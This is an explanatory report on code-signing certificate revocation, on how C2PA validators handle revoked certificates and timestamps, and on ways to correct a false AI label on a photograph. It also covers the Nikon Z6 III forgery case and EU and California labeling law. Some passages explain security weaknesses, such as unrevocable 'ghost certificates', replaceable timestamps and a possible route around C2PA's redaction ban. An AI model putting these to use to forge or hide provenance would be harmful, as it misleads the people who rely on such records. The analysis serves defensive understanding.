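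*Certified Malware*, a 2017 study by Kim and colleagues, used reports from 10.9 million computers with Symantec's security software. The researchers removed adware and similar unwanted programs and counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it. This left 325 files, of which 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. The researchers attributed 72 of these certificates to stolen keys, 3 to developers' infected machines and 27 to certificate authorities that had issued them to impostors or shell companies. They couldn't classify the rest.

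Authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates, and in seven of those cases the revocation's effective date was too late to cover all the malware. The researchers estimated that 80% of such certificates remain unrevoked more than five years after their first use on malware. The strict threshold makes it very likely that the files were malicious, but also makes the sample small.

The 2018 study examined 145,582 certificates and checked the authorities' revocation lists every day from April to September 2017. It checked daily because the lists give the date a revocation takes effect but not the day the authority announced it. For the 254 certificates where the announcement could be compared with the first detection of the malware, the delay averaged 171.4 days, with a median of 38, although the industry's rules required authorities to revoke within seven days of an alert unless the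 certificate's owner gave a good reason to wait.

To estimate how many bad certificates nobody had found, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / p

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of certificates in two collections, p is the number that appear in both, and N is the estimated total. If one collection has 100 certificates, the other has 80 and they share 20, the estimate is 400, although the two together contain only 160. In the study, the estimate was on average 2.74 times the observed number. The true total is probably higher than the estimate, because security companies exchange samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

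Of the 5,410 revoked certificates, 83% had a soft revocation. The paper's summary lists 62 certificates and 402 malicious files for which authorities set the revocation date too late, but its detailed analysis lists 45 certificates and 250 files. The largest error was 1,019 days. The web domain for one revocation list had lapsed and was for sale, so a buyer could have controlled the list. When Windows couldn't reach the revocation data, it generally let a program run without a warning, and many browsers did the same with websites.

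The newest and largest study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026), analyzed 3,216,113 signed malicious files from 2006 to 2024. Windows would reject the signatures on most of them, but 11,797 certificates from recognized authorities had also signed malware, and authorities had revoked only 17.56% of those certificates. The 2017 revocation rate was 24%, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the 2026 study counted a file as malicious if just three antivirus products flagged it.

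Among the revoked certificates that could be checked, 23.78% had a wrong effective revocation date, about the same share as in 2017. Certificate authorities now often avoid choosing a date, and 69.5% of these revocations were hard, meaning they invalidated every signature made with the certificate.

Zhao and colleagues also found certificates that can no longer be revoked, which they call "ghost certificates". A revocation list must be signed, and by default Windows requires the signature to come from the certificate that issued the publisher's certificate. Once the issuing certificate expires, the certificate authority may have to destroy that certificate's key, and then it can't sign a revocation that Windows will accept. Malware with an old timestamp still passes the signature check. Of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates that had signed malware, 3,789 met these conditions.

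### Revoking a publisher or blocking a file

Revoking a certificate also affects every good program that the publisher signed with it. SolarWinds had signed the altered Orion updates with a certificate it also used for many other products, including a port scanner and a file-transfer server, which were not known to contain the backdoor. In January 2021 it announced that the certificate would be revoked on March 8. Before then it rebuilt all the affected products, signed them with a new certificate and released them again, and customers had to update or reinstall them. According to SolarWinds (2021), nobody could attach the new certificate to an old copy.

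Revocation was also a weak remedy for the backdoor. SolarWinds expected Windows to refuse new installations of the old software, but warned that customers who had already installed it might see no immediate effect. Those customers included the ones most in danger, who were running an altered update. According to SolarWinds' *Tales From the Support Queue*, Microsoft and other security companies had begun flagging an affected file before March 8.

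Security software can block individual programs by using a list of hashes of known bad files. A program on the list won't run, whatever its signature, and the publisher's other programs are unaffected. Such lists can also block files that revoking a certificate can't. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2016 certificate, which the authority can no longer revoke, that had signed more than 60 harmless programs before it signed malware, including a file linked to a known espionage group. Windows blocks that file but still accepts other malware signed with the same certificate.

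The main weakness of blocking single files is that someone has to find each one, and an attacker who holds the key can change a byte, sign again and get a file with a new hash. Files that are faulty by mistake are easier to block because nobody is trying to evade the list. CrowdStrike added its faulty channel file to Falcon's list of known bad files, according to the trade magazine Intelligent Tech Channels. Every copy of that version had the same hash, so one entry identified them all, but it couldn't help a computer that crashed before it could connect.

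## Does revoking a certificate undo the wrong claims signed with it?

The maker of the editing program in the flooded street example could ask its certificate authority to revoke the certificate behind the false AI label. At best, validators would then reject the label. Revocation wouldn't replace it with a correct one, and it could invalidate thousands of correct records that the program signed for other customers. Some validators wouldn't detect the revocation, because C2PA lets them skip the check.

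### How a validator treats a revoked certificate

Suppose the photographer exports her picture on November 12, 2026. Just before signing, the program queries the certificate authority through OCSP and stores the answer next to the signature, as C2PA recommends. The signature also gets a trusted timestamp. In plain words, the stored answer looks like this:

```
certificate:     Example Software Inc.
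status:          good
answer covers:   November 10 to November 17, 2026
```

On November 24 the company finds the bug, which has been in the program since November 1. At its request, the authority revokes the certificate as of November 1. Anyone who queries the authority now gets a different answer:

```
certificate:     Example Software Inc.
status:          revoked
revoked as of:   November 1, 2026
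answer covers:   November 24 to December 1, 2026
```

Under version 2.3 of the specification from C2PA, a validator deals with the signer's certificate in these steps:

1. If the certificate gives no way to query its status, the validator treats it as not revoked.
2. Otherwise the validator looks in the file for stored answers. There may be several, because a program that adds a later manifest can include a newer one.
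3. If a stored answer is "good" and covers the time of signing or a later period, the validator may accept the certificate and stop. This requires a trusted timestamp. If the stored answer is "revoked", the validator must reject the record.
4. If no stored answer settles the matter, the validator may query the authority or skip the query.
5. If it queries the authority and the answer is "revoked", it compares the revocation date with the trusted timestamp. A signature made before the revocation date passes. A signature without a timestamp fails.

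The record of the flooded street has a "good" answer that covers November 12, so the rules let a validator stop at step 3 and accept the false label. They also let a validator query the authority anyway, find that the revocation took effect on November 1, and reject the record. Storing the answer is sensible because it protects genuine pictures if someone later steals the key. But it also protects the false label, because the authority issued the answer before anyone knew about the bug.

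If the program had stored no answer, the validator could still skip the query and report `signingCredential.ocsp.skipped`. C2PA classes this result as information, as it does when the authority doesn't respond or doesn't know the certificate. Only a confirmed revocation counts as a failure, so the picture can keep the rating "trusted" in the other three cases.

This rule still applies in version 2.4 of the specification, judging by validator code that Google (2026) wrote for it. The code reads stored answers but never queries the authority. If no stored answer establishes the certificate's status, the code reports the skipped check as information and continues. According to a comment in the code, the check succeeds if the status is "good or unknown".

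Taken literally, version 2.3 would make step 5 useless by also requiring the time of signing to fall within the period that the authority's answer covers. An answer fetched on November 25 covers November 24 to December 1, but the photographer's picture dates from November 12, so the validator would have to reject the record even if the answer were "good". A strict validator that queried the authority would therefore reject almost every picture more than a week or two old. The drafters can hardly have meant this, since C2PA promises in its security guidance that people can validate manifests indefinitely. The rule for stored answers also has a gap. It doesn't mention the revocation date, so a "revoked" answer that someone adds to a file later can invalidate a record signed long before the revocation took effect.

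Rejection leaves the photographer only slightly better off. C2PA recommends that software not display data from an invalid manifest, and requires a warning if it does. The picture desk will no longer see a trusted statement that AI made her photograph, but it won't see one that a camera took it either. An editor who doesn't know about the bug may conclude that somebody tampered with the file.

Revocation also doesn't affect later signatures by other companies. Suppose the newspaper crops the picture on November 13 in another company's program. That program has to validate the existing record first. Every check passes at that point, and the program stores the results in the new manifest. After the revocation, the older manifest may fail, but the newer one is still valid and still contains the passing results.

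### Ten bad days out of a hundred

Suppose a company signs 10,000 images a day with one key for 100 days, a million in all. A bug on days 41 to 50 puts a false AI label on 20,000 of the 100,000 images signed on those days. Every record has a trusted timestamp, and every validator queries the authority and compares the dates.

| What the authority does | Records that fail | False labels among them | Correct records among them |
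|---|---|---|---|
| Revokes everything, from day 1 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Learns of the bug after day 100, revokes from day 41 | 600,000 | 20,000 | 580,000 |
| Learns of the bug at the end of day 50, revokes from day 41 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Learns of the bug after day 100, revokes from that day on | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revoking everything invalidates 49 correct records for each false label. Finding the bug on day 50 cuts this to four per false label, though the company then needs a new certificate for everything it signs from day 51. The last row shows the easiest mistake to make. If the authority dates the revocation to the day it acts, every false label stays valid.

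C2PA's rules permit all of these choices. The authority sets the date, and C2PA says an advantage of timestamps is that revocation "can be applied to subsets of signatures by time-stamp". But an authority can only revoke everything from some date onward, because a revocation has a start date and no end date. It can't revoke only days 41 to 50. An authority can lift a temporary revocation, but C2PA then treats the certificate as not revoked, and the false labels pass again.

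The right revocation date is easier to find for a bug than for a stolen key, because the company can look up when it released the faulty version.

These figures depend on assumptions about timestamps and validators. Without timestamps, any revocation makes all million records fail, whatever date the authority chooses. If the company stored a "good" answer with each signature and validators check no further, none of the records fail. Most readers would probably see a result between these extremes, with some validators rejecting a record that others still mark as trusted.

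The company could limit the damage in advance by using more keys. With a new key every day, it could revoke the ten certificates from days 41 to 50 and lose 80,000 correct records, even if it found the bug a year later. With one key per image, it could revoke exactly the 20,000 wrong records, but only if it knew which ones they were. Each query about a single-image certificate would also show the authority which picture someone was looking at.

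C2PA can also act against a whole certificate authority. An entry on a trust list can have an end date, after which validators accept no new signatures that depend on that authority. This would be an extreme response to one customer's bug, because it would affect all the authority's other customers.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

After Adam Horshack showed that the Nikon Z6 III would sign pictures it hadn't taken, Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued for the signing feature.

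Nikon introduced the service with a firmware update on August 27, 2025, mainly for media organizations and others who need a high level of trustworthiness. It confirmed the flaw on September 4 and had suspended the service by the next day, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing certificates to new users, but cameras that already had one could still sign pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that a camera lost its certificate only when its owner synchronized it with Nikon's cloud service, so an owner could continue signing false pictures by keeping the camera offline.

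Horshack then produced a better forgery, this time without photographing a screen. He generated an image of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's raw file format and inserted the data into a file from his second camera. The signing camera accepted the file through the same picture-combining feature and signed the result.

Shortly before September 22, Nikon emailed registered users to say it would invalidate all the certificates issued since the launch. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the email. The credentials on pictures signed with those certificates "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This affected photographers who had used the feature honestly too, and the email offered them no replacement record.

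The revocation had an effect only when validation tools checked for it. PetaPixel reported on September 22 that Horshack's images failed validation when a tester forced the tools to check for revocation, but passed by default because the tools didn't check. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source program for reading and writing manifests, to make the check the default. Nikon could do little about the default because other organizations wrote the validators. *Photo news*, a column on the German technology site heise, also noted that other test sites continued to accept the falsified images.

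Sources disagree about when the revocation took place. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the white paper that advises against relying on C2PA for journalism, dates it to November 2025, but September is more likely. Horshack's images failed a forced check by September 22, and the white paper, dated April 23, 2026, describes a test "over six months" after the revocation, which doesn't fit a November revocation. Nikon may have revoked other certificates later, but the ones used to sign Horshack's images were evidently among the first.

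In that test, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on an AI image from Horshack's camera as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported the image as invalid, but apparently for some other reason, because neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked. A picture desk using Adobe's tool would still have seen a valid camera record on an AI-generated picture half a year after Nikon told its customers that these records proved nothing.

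### Five security goals

The test was part of a security analysis by researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor and Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency. They describe it as the first comprehensive independent analysis of C2PA. They examined the specification, several validators and the conformance program, through which C2PA certifies products. They analyzed the specification with formal methods, modeling the protocol mathematically and systematically working out what an attacker could make happen. If the model allows a run in which the camera and the validator have different timestamps for the same picture, the protocol doesn't guarantee that they agree.

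The researchers tested five goals. They say C2PA claims only the first two, and that they added the other three because they consider them essential for any such system.

| Goal | What a validator should do | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Detect changes to the signed record | Some validators accept records signed with revoked or stolen keys |
| Weak file integrity | Detect changes to the protected part of the file | The same weakness lets an attacker sign an altered file |
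| Timestamp agreement | Agree with the signer on the timestamp | Anyone can replace the timestamp unnoticed |
| Validator consistency | Agree with other validators that use the same specification and trust lists | Validators contradict one another about the same file |
| Strong file integrity | Detect a change to any part of the file | The researchers changed the location stored in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, and a validator displayed the false location |

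They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five goals. That is harsh on the first two, because an attacker needs a stolen key or a camera that will sign material from outside the camera, and without either, a changed record still fails verification. But the Nikon flaw gave attackers such a camera, and revocation was supposed to be the remedy.

The replaceable timestamp also matters for revocation, because the comparison of dates depends on it. The signature doesn't cover the timestamp, so anybody with a copy of the file can remove the timestamp and request a new one for the same signature. Validators then display the new date without any sign that it may not be the original.

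An honest timestamping service certifies only the present time, so this trick can make a record look newer but not older. It can't make a false label from day 45 appear to be from day 40, before a revocation on day 41. But it can cause a validator to reject a correct record. If an attacker gives a picture from day 30 a timestamp from day 120, a validator with access to the day 41 revocation will reject it. Backdating a record would take a dishonest timestamping service or a key stolen from one. C2PA doesn't require validators to check whether a timestamping service's certificate has been revoked, so they may not detect this. The researchers suggest putting timestamps inside the signed part of the record, where nobody could replace them.

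Product certification doesn't catch these problems. According to the researchers, the conformance program sets no security requirements for validators and relies largely on what companies report about their own products, without testing them or reading their code. Adobe's Inspect and Verifieddit are both certified, although they gave opposite results on the Nikon image. The program is stricter about certificate authorities. C2PA admits only those that meet a written policy, which it says matches or exceeds industry best practices.

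### Why C2PA lets validators skip the check

Neither C2PA nor Adobe seems to have published a direct reply to the analysis, but the specification cites privacy as a reason for making the query optional. A query about a certificate can reveal to an observer which picture someone is checking. The risk is greatest when each camera has its own certificate, because the certificate authority could then learn when people look at a particular photographer's work. Someone checking a leaked picture of a protest might have good reason to keep this secret. C2PA also lists privacy among its design goals in version 2.2, including control over data about what people view.

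The researchers accept that privacy matters but think C2PA's ban on revocation lists is a mistake on privacy grounds as well as security grounds. A validator that downloads an authority's complete list doesn't reveal which certificate it is checking. The researchers seem to be right. Browser makers already distribute such lists in compact form, and C2PA covers far fewer authorities than the web does, so a validator could download a small file once a day and check every picture against it without sending a query.

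Regular lists would have helped with Nikon, where validators never checked for revocation. They would help less with the flooded street unless C2PA also required validators to give a newer revocation with an earlier effective date priority over a stored "good" answer. The current rules allow this but don't require it.

The specification has changed somewhat since the researchers began. Version 2.2, from May 2025, clarified how validators should handle revocation and let programs add revocation answers to a file after signing. Version 2.3, from December 2025, again clarified how to handle OCSP answers. The researchers say that version 2.3 and Google's Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, doesn't address any of their concerns. Google's validator code supports that claim on revocation, because software written for version 2.4 can still leave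 out the revocation query.

### A record that stopped validating

A record can also fail validation without any revocation. The researchers give the example of an image from a C2PA pilot program run by the Arizona Secretary of State. It validated in January 2025 but failed a year later in Adobe's Inspect and the Content Authenticity Initiative's checking tool, although the file hadn't changed and the researchers report no error in what it records.

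They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. A trusted timestamp would have kept the record valid, so the Arizona image probably lacked a usable one. The researchers point out that US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months. Other rules require some financial records to be kept for 25 months and political advertising files for two years. A one-year certificate would expire before any of these periods ended.

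An archive can prevent this by adding a timestamp before the certificate expires. Since version 2.2, a program can add one to an existing record in an update manifest, which adds information without changing the picture. The timestamp certifies only that the signature exists when the timestamp is made, so one made after the certificate expires doesn't help, and the office would have to sign the image again.

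The flooded street's record has a timestamp and a stored "good" answer, so under the same rules its false label can outlast the Arizona image's record by decades.

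## How can one wrong claim be corrected, and who must correct it?

Revoking a certificate can affect thousands of records, but the photographer of the flooded street needs only one value in one record changed. Nobody, including the company that signed the record, can change that value without invalidating the record. The company could sign again with its private key, but that would create a new record with a new date.

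Under version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, later claims may remove some assertions, but nobody can modify an assertion once a claim includes it. A correction therefore has to remove the wrong statement or add another signed statement.

### Removing a statement

C2PA calls the removal of an assertion "redaction", and redaction is mainly meant to protect privacy. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.83.0*, the documentation of an open-source C2PA library, gives the example of removing data such as GPS coordinates before distributing a picture. The program deletes the assertion or overwrites it with zeros, and lists the assertion's address in a new signed claim.

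The old signature still verifies because it covers the hash of the deleted assertion, not the assertion itself, and the hash stays in the old claim. The validator skips the hash comparison for any assertion whose address is on the list of redacted assertions. The address includes the assertion's name, so readers can still tell what kind of information is missing. Google's *actions assertion.proto* (2026), code based on version 2.4 of the specification, also requires the entry for a redaction to give a reason.

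Redaction can't help the photographer, because her false AI label is in the list of actions. Version 2.3 prohibits redacting that list, which C2PA considers essential to understanding a file's history. If a program does it anyway, the validator rejects the new claim with `assertion.action.redacted`. Without this rule, anyone could generate a picture, delete the AI label and keep an otherwise valid record, because a validator can't tell whether a deleted label was true.

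C2PA's July 2026 announcement describes a second place for AI information, an assertion called `c2pa.ai-disclosure`, which covers the model and the degree of human oversight. Version 2.3 protects only the list of actions and the hashes that tie a record to its file from removal. If the same limits apply to the new assertion, a company that put the false claim in both places could have it removed from the new assertion, but the picture would still carry the AI label in its list of actions.

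There may be a way around the ban. Suppose a second program opens the picture of the flooded street and adds a manifest with an ingredient assertion that points to the old manifest. A third program may redact that assertion. Unless something else refers to the old manifest, the third program must then delete it, which removes the false label. But the second manifest still lists `c2pa.opened`, an action that needs an ingredient, so a validator may report `assertion.action.ingredientMismatch`. If the method works, it can hide a true label just as well, so a picture desk should be suspicious of a history with such a gap.

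### Adding a later record

When the picture hasn't changed, a program can add information in an update manifest, which points to the manifest it updates and contains no new hash of the picture. In version 2.3, the only actions it may list are opening a file, publishing it, editing its metadata and redacting an assertion. None of these describes how the picture was made, so an update manifest can't contain a corrected version of the first entry in the history.

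The company could write the correction as an assertion of its own. C2PA lets companies define assertions under their own domain names, and validators check little more than their hashes. For the flooded street, the content might look like this:

```
"com.example-software.correction": {
  "corrects":    "c2pa.actions.v2 in the previous manifest",
  "signedValue": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia",
  "correction":  "a person edited an existing file of unknown origin",
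  "reason":      "export bug in version 3.1"
}
```

This update manifest could pass every check, and a person who read it would understand the mistake. But other companies' software wouldn't be able to interpret the assertion. A social network that looks for AI values would still find the old one and label the photograph. The approach could only work widely if C2PA defined a standard correction assertion and required validators to display it next to the statement it corrects.

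The company can also add a standard manifest, which does contain a new hash of the picture. This manifest can contradict the old one and both can pass validation, because version 2.3 has no failure code for two manifests that disagree about whether AI made a picture. But a later program that uses the flooded street picture as an ingredient can't declare the right source for it, because the picture already has its own manifest.

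A validator treats the last manifest in the file as the active one and returns results for it and the older manifests it refers to. Software that displays only the active manifest hides the false label, but it would also hide a true AI label on a generated picture that someone had opened and saved again. Software that reads the history in order reaches the old manifest and reports that AI made the photograph. Programs that are better at uncovering hidden AI use are therefore more likely to repeat the mistake.

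A correction is easier if the manifest is stored outside the file. C2PA allows a company to keep a manifest on a server and put only its address in the picture. The company could then sign a new manifest for the same picture and store it at the same address, and everyone who checked the file afterward would get the corrected record. But whoever controls the address can replace a true record just as easily, and readers may not notice. A validator without an internet connection also finds no record.

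### What the photographer can do

The photographer doesn't hold the signing key, so she can't use most of these methods. She has four practical options, each with a drawback.

| Option | What it fixes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Export again from the original | The new file has an accurate record | The original date of signing, and any copies already sent out |
| Strip the record | The file no longer carries a false label | All signed evidence about the picture |
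| Have someone else sign it | A trusted organization vouches for the correction | The false label may remain in the history |
| Appeal to the platform | One platform's label | Nothing in the file changes |

If she still has the file from her camera, her best option is to export the photo again. She opens the file in a corrected version of the program, straightens the horizon and exports it. The new record shows that a person opened and edited an existing file. Her camera doesn't sign files, so the validator reports `ingredient.unknownProvenance`, which is accurate. She must not start from the faulty JPEG, because the program should then copy the old manifest into the new file.

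The new record is timestamped after the dispute began, so an editor may wonder why she produced a cleaner version only after someone questioned the first. Sending the camera file, the pictures she took just before and after it, and the company's notice about the bug would help. Copies of the first export will still have the false label.

She can strip the record by taking a screenshot, but she then loses the evidence that nobody has altered the file since export. The World Privacy Forum, a research group that studied the standard, warns that missing C2PA data can also count against a file. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, but adds that nobody should judge a file on this alone.

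Removing the manifest may not get rid of the false label. If the editing program's maker has stored a copy, a watermark or fingerprint can lead a checker back to it. The photographer might then look as if she had tried to hide the use of AI.

The newspaper could examine her evidence and sign the picture itself. C2PA's explainer says that people can trust a picture with an incomplete history based on who signed the active manifest. Readers would be relying on the newspaper's judgment, which is reasonable if it has seen the camera file. Version 2.3 recommends but does not require that programs keep the manifests of the files they open, so the newspaper could leave the old manifest out. Simple software then wouldn't find the false label, but readers wouldn't know there had been a dispute. It would be more honest to keep the old manifest and add an explanation.

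The photographer could also sign the picture with a certificate she makes herself. A validator would rate her record as valid but not trusted, so it would carry less weight than the company's false record.

An appeal to a platform changes only what that platform shows, and the next platform that reads the picture's record will start again from the false label. Pinterest, for example, introduced "AI modified" labels in 2025 and lets people appeal labels they think are wrong. The reviewer has to weigh the photographer's word against a signed record from a well-known company, so a successful appeal will probably depend on the same camera file she would need for a new export.

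Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain when a platform removes content, makes it less visible, stops payments for it or suspends an account. Users have at least six months to complain, and the platform may not rely on automated systems alone to decide the complaint. Article 20 doesn't cover a label by itself, so the photographer depends on the platform's own rules if it only labels her photo of the flooded street. If the platform also shows the photo to fewer people because of the label, she can challenge that restriction under Article 20.

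### Switching off one statement

Some other systems for signed records let an issuer withdraw a single statement. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, publishes a format for verifiable credentials, which are signed statements such as digital diplomas. Its *Bitstring Status List* standard, completed in 2025, assigns each credential a bit in a long list. The bit is 0 while the credential stands and 1 if the issuer has withdrawn it. The issuer signs and publishes the whole list.

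If the editing program had issued its AI label as a verifiable credential, it would have included a pointer like this, with a plain description in place of the list's address:

```
"credentialStatus": {
  "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
  "statusPurpose": "revocation",
  "statusListIndex": "48213",
  "statusListCredential": "list 11 on the company's server"
}
```

The correction would then go as follows:

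1. On November 12, the program signs the label and assigns it position 48,213, where the bit is 0.
2. On November 24, the company finds the bug, changes the bit to 1 and signs the list again.
3. On November 25, the picture desk's software checks the signature on the label, which still verifies. It then downloads list 11, finds a 1 at position 48,213 and rejects the label.

Other customers' labels are unaffected. In the earlier example of a million signed images with 20,000 false labels, the company would change only 20,000 bits. The full list would take up 125 kilobytes uncompressed. To find the false labels, the company would still need a log of what each customer's file looked like when it arrived.

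Status lists also avoid most of the privacy problem with OCSP, because the software downloads the whole list. The standard requires each list to have at least 131,072 positions, so the company learns that someone has checked a picture on the list but not which one.

Changing the bit would remove the false AI label from the photographer's picture but wouldn't replace it with a correct one. But the standard lets an issuer use a list to announce that a newer credential is available, so the company could sign a replacement and direct software to it. The standard also distinguishes a permanent withdrawal from a suspension, which the issuer can lift. A suspension would suit the first days after a complaint, when the company doesn't yet know whether the label is wrong.

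C2PA removed support for verifiable credentials in version 2.0 of its specification, in January 2024. It had used them for information about people and organizations, not for the AI label, so keeping them wouldn't have solved the photographer's problem. To get the same effect, C2PA would have to add a status pointer to each manifest and require validators to follow it. If it made the check optional, as it does with OCSP, many validators would probably skip it.

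### Replacing a statement in a public log

A log of signed statements can keep the wrong claim and show the correction next to it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has designed such a system, called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). It resembles the Certificate Transparency logs for websites, but its entries can be signed statements about anything.

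An issuer signs a statement and sends it to the operator of a log. The operator checks the statement against the log's published rules, adds it to the end of the log and returns a receipt, which is a short proof that the statement is in the log. Nobody can later change or delete an entry without breaking the proofs for the others.

For the flooded street, the log might contain these two entries:

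```
entry 5,210,877   November 12   Example Software Inc.
  subject:    picture 9c1f...
  statement:  an AI model created this picture

entry 5,388,140   November 24   Example Software Inc.
  subject:    picture 9c1f...
  statement:  replaces entry 5,210,877, which was wrong;
              a person edited an existing file of unknown origin
```

The receipts are small because the log combines its entries in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the resulting hashes until only one is left. To prove that the log includes an entry, the operator supplies only one hash for each round. With 5.4 million entries, that is at most 23 hashes, or 736 bytes with SHA-256.

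The picture desk's software looks up the picture, finds both entries and shows the later one. Readers learn the right answer, what the company had claimed before and when it made the correction. If the company had corrected the label quietly after the newspaper complained, the log would show that too.

But a receipt proves only that an entry exists, not that it is the latest. If the desk's software checks only the statement and receipt stored in the file, the false label passes. Similarly, a stored "good" answer can let a label pass after the authority has revoked its signing certificate. The software has to query the log for newer entries, which can reveal which picture someone is checking. The lookup also fails if a social network has compressed the picture, because compression changes its hash.

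SCITT leaves the content of statements to the people who issue them. Checkers have to agree on who may replace an entry before a later one can replace it. If only the original issuer can do so, the photographer depends on the company to admit its mistake. If anyone can, a person who generated a picture can replace its entry with one claiming that a camera took it. A reasonable rule would let only the issuer replace a statement but also display other people's objections, with their names. The log would then include the photographer's side, and readers could decide how much weight to give it.

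Like the web's certificate logs, a SCITT log can't reveal an error the issuer hasn't noticed, because the operator checks only who signed an entry and whether it meets the log's rules.

### What the software company has to do

The company that signed the label bears primary responsibility for it, because the label is under `created_assertions`. The company is also the only party that can fix the program, find out which exports the bug affected, and sign a correction that others have reason to believe.

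A company can limit this responsibility when it builds its software. *Writing assertions and actions*, a developer guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, includes a sample manifest that marks a camera's capture data with `"created": false`, meaning that the signer isn't making that statement itself. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification extended this choice to the list of actions. A program could therefore pass along an AI label from another tool without vouching for it. That is fair when the information came from elsewhere, but it would be an evasion if the signing program had made up the label because of its own bug. Readers are unlikely to notice the difference, since few will ever see which list a label came from.

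C2PA requires a program that creates content to give a digital source type "with an appropriate value", so the flooded street's label breaks the standard even though no validator can detect the violation. The specification defines what a program must write and what a validator must check, but it sets no deadline for correcting a false label and does not require anyone to inform the people affected. Web certificate authorities, by contrast, must publicly explain an error within days. C2PA offers its specification "as is" and disclaims liability for how companies use it.

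C2PA's conformance program is the obvious place for duties to correct wrong claims, because a company must get its product through the program before it can get a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list. The program opened in June 2025, according to the World Privacy Forum. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) has a chapter on it.

The program gives each signing product an assurance level, which rates how well the product protects its private key and the software that puts the claim together, not how accurate its claims are. Google announced in September 2025 that the camera app on its Pixel 10 phones had reached Level 2, then the highest level, because of security chips in the phone and checks that the app and the phone's system are genuine. These protections make it harder for an attacker to sign a false record with someone else's product. The product that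 signed the false label on the flooded street could have the highest level and still make that mistake, because the mistake came from its own unaltered software, using a well-protected key.

C2PA's certificate policy sets rules for how certificate authorities check applicants, issue certificates and revoke them. Authorities usually revoke a certificate because its key was stolen or its information is wrong. Neither applies here, since the certificate correctly names the company and the company still controls its key. C2PA could decide that a product that attaches false labels no longer meets the standard and remove it from the program. This would put pressure on the company to fix the bug, but it would not correct the photographer's label.

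C2PA could close this gap by following the web's example. It could require a company that discovers false labels to publish the affected versions, the dates and the conditions that triggered the bug, and to sign corrections for the exports it can identify. The notice would take little work and would help at once, because picture desks could discount labels that fit the description. The corrections would take more work and couldn't begin until there was a standard way to write them.

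### What the law requires

The EU and California both require AI labels, but their rules mainly address missing labels. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output, in a machine-readable way, as artificially generated or manipulated. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

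Article 50(2) exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in. Straightening a horizon doesn't involve generative AI, so the company had no duty to mark the photograph of the flooded street. But Article 50(2) doesn't prohibit unnecessary marks either. Its closest provision requires marking methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". A regulator could plausibly argue that a program isn't reliable if it marks real photographs as AI-made. But the duty concerns the output of AI systems, and a company could reply that an ordinary photograph isn't such output.

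The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market by then until February 2027 to comply, but the Parliament and Council agreed in May 2026 on a deadline of December 2, 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts began drafting for the Commission in 2025, fills in the technical details. Its drafts call for several layers of marking, including signed metadata and an invisible watermark, so that some trace survives if a platform deletes the metadata. This protects true labels, but it could also make false ones harder to remove. If the buggy program had also put an AI watermark in the photo of the flooded street, a second check would seem to confirm the mistake, and the photographer couldn't remove the label by deleting the metadata.

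California's AI Transparency Act, which began to apply on the same day in August, requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. As far as is feasible, the disclosure must include the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. The penalty is 5,000 dollars per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The act sets no penalty for adding the disclosure to an image that no AI system created or altered.

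One provision of the act could help with errors. Providers must offer a free tool that detects their own AI content, collect user feedback on how well it works, and use relevant feedback when they try to improve it. The photographer could report her picture this way. The provider would have to consider her report when improving the tool, but it wouldn't have to correct her file or answer her.

From January 2027, an amendment to the act will require large online platforms to show users when a file contains provenance data that reliably indicates generative AI or camera capture. It will also forbid them to knowingly strip such data. The word "reliably" gives a platform grounds to ignore a label it knows is false, but removing the record from the file is riskier because the ban on stripping has no clear exception for false data. A cautious platform would probably stop displaying the label but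 leave the record in the file, so the next site to receive the file would also receive the false record.

Under both sets of rules, someone who loses sales because of a false AI label has to rely on general law, for example by making a contract claim against the software company. Software licenses often limit such claims.

EU law also gives special weight to some signatures. Under the eIDAS regulation (910/2014), a company can use a qualified electronic seal, which requires an approved device and a certificate from a supervised provider. Article 35(2) creates a presumption that the sealed data are intact and that their stated origin is correct, but not that the data are true. A C2PA signature doesn't automatically qualify, because being on C2PA's trust list doesn't confer EU approval.

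If the editing program's maker had used a qualified seal and the photographer sued over the false label, the court would presume that the record came from the company and that nobody had altered it. That presumption would help her, because the company couldn't simply deny having issued the label. She would still have to show that the label was false, and she would need the file from her camera to do so.

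## What does a signed statement about an AI model leave unproved?

Companies sign statements about AI models as well as pictures, and in both cases an error made before signing remains afterward. Suppose a hospital is considering MedAnswer, a model that answers patients' questions about medicines, from a company called Example Labs (both are fictional). Example Labs started with a model released by another company (the base model) and trained it further on medical text (fine-tuning). The hospital might receive a signature on the model's files, a signed account of how Example Labs made the model, and signed evidence from a processor that a safety test ran on the model.

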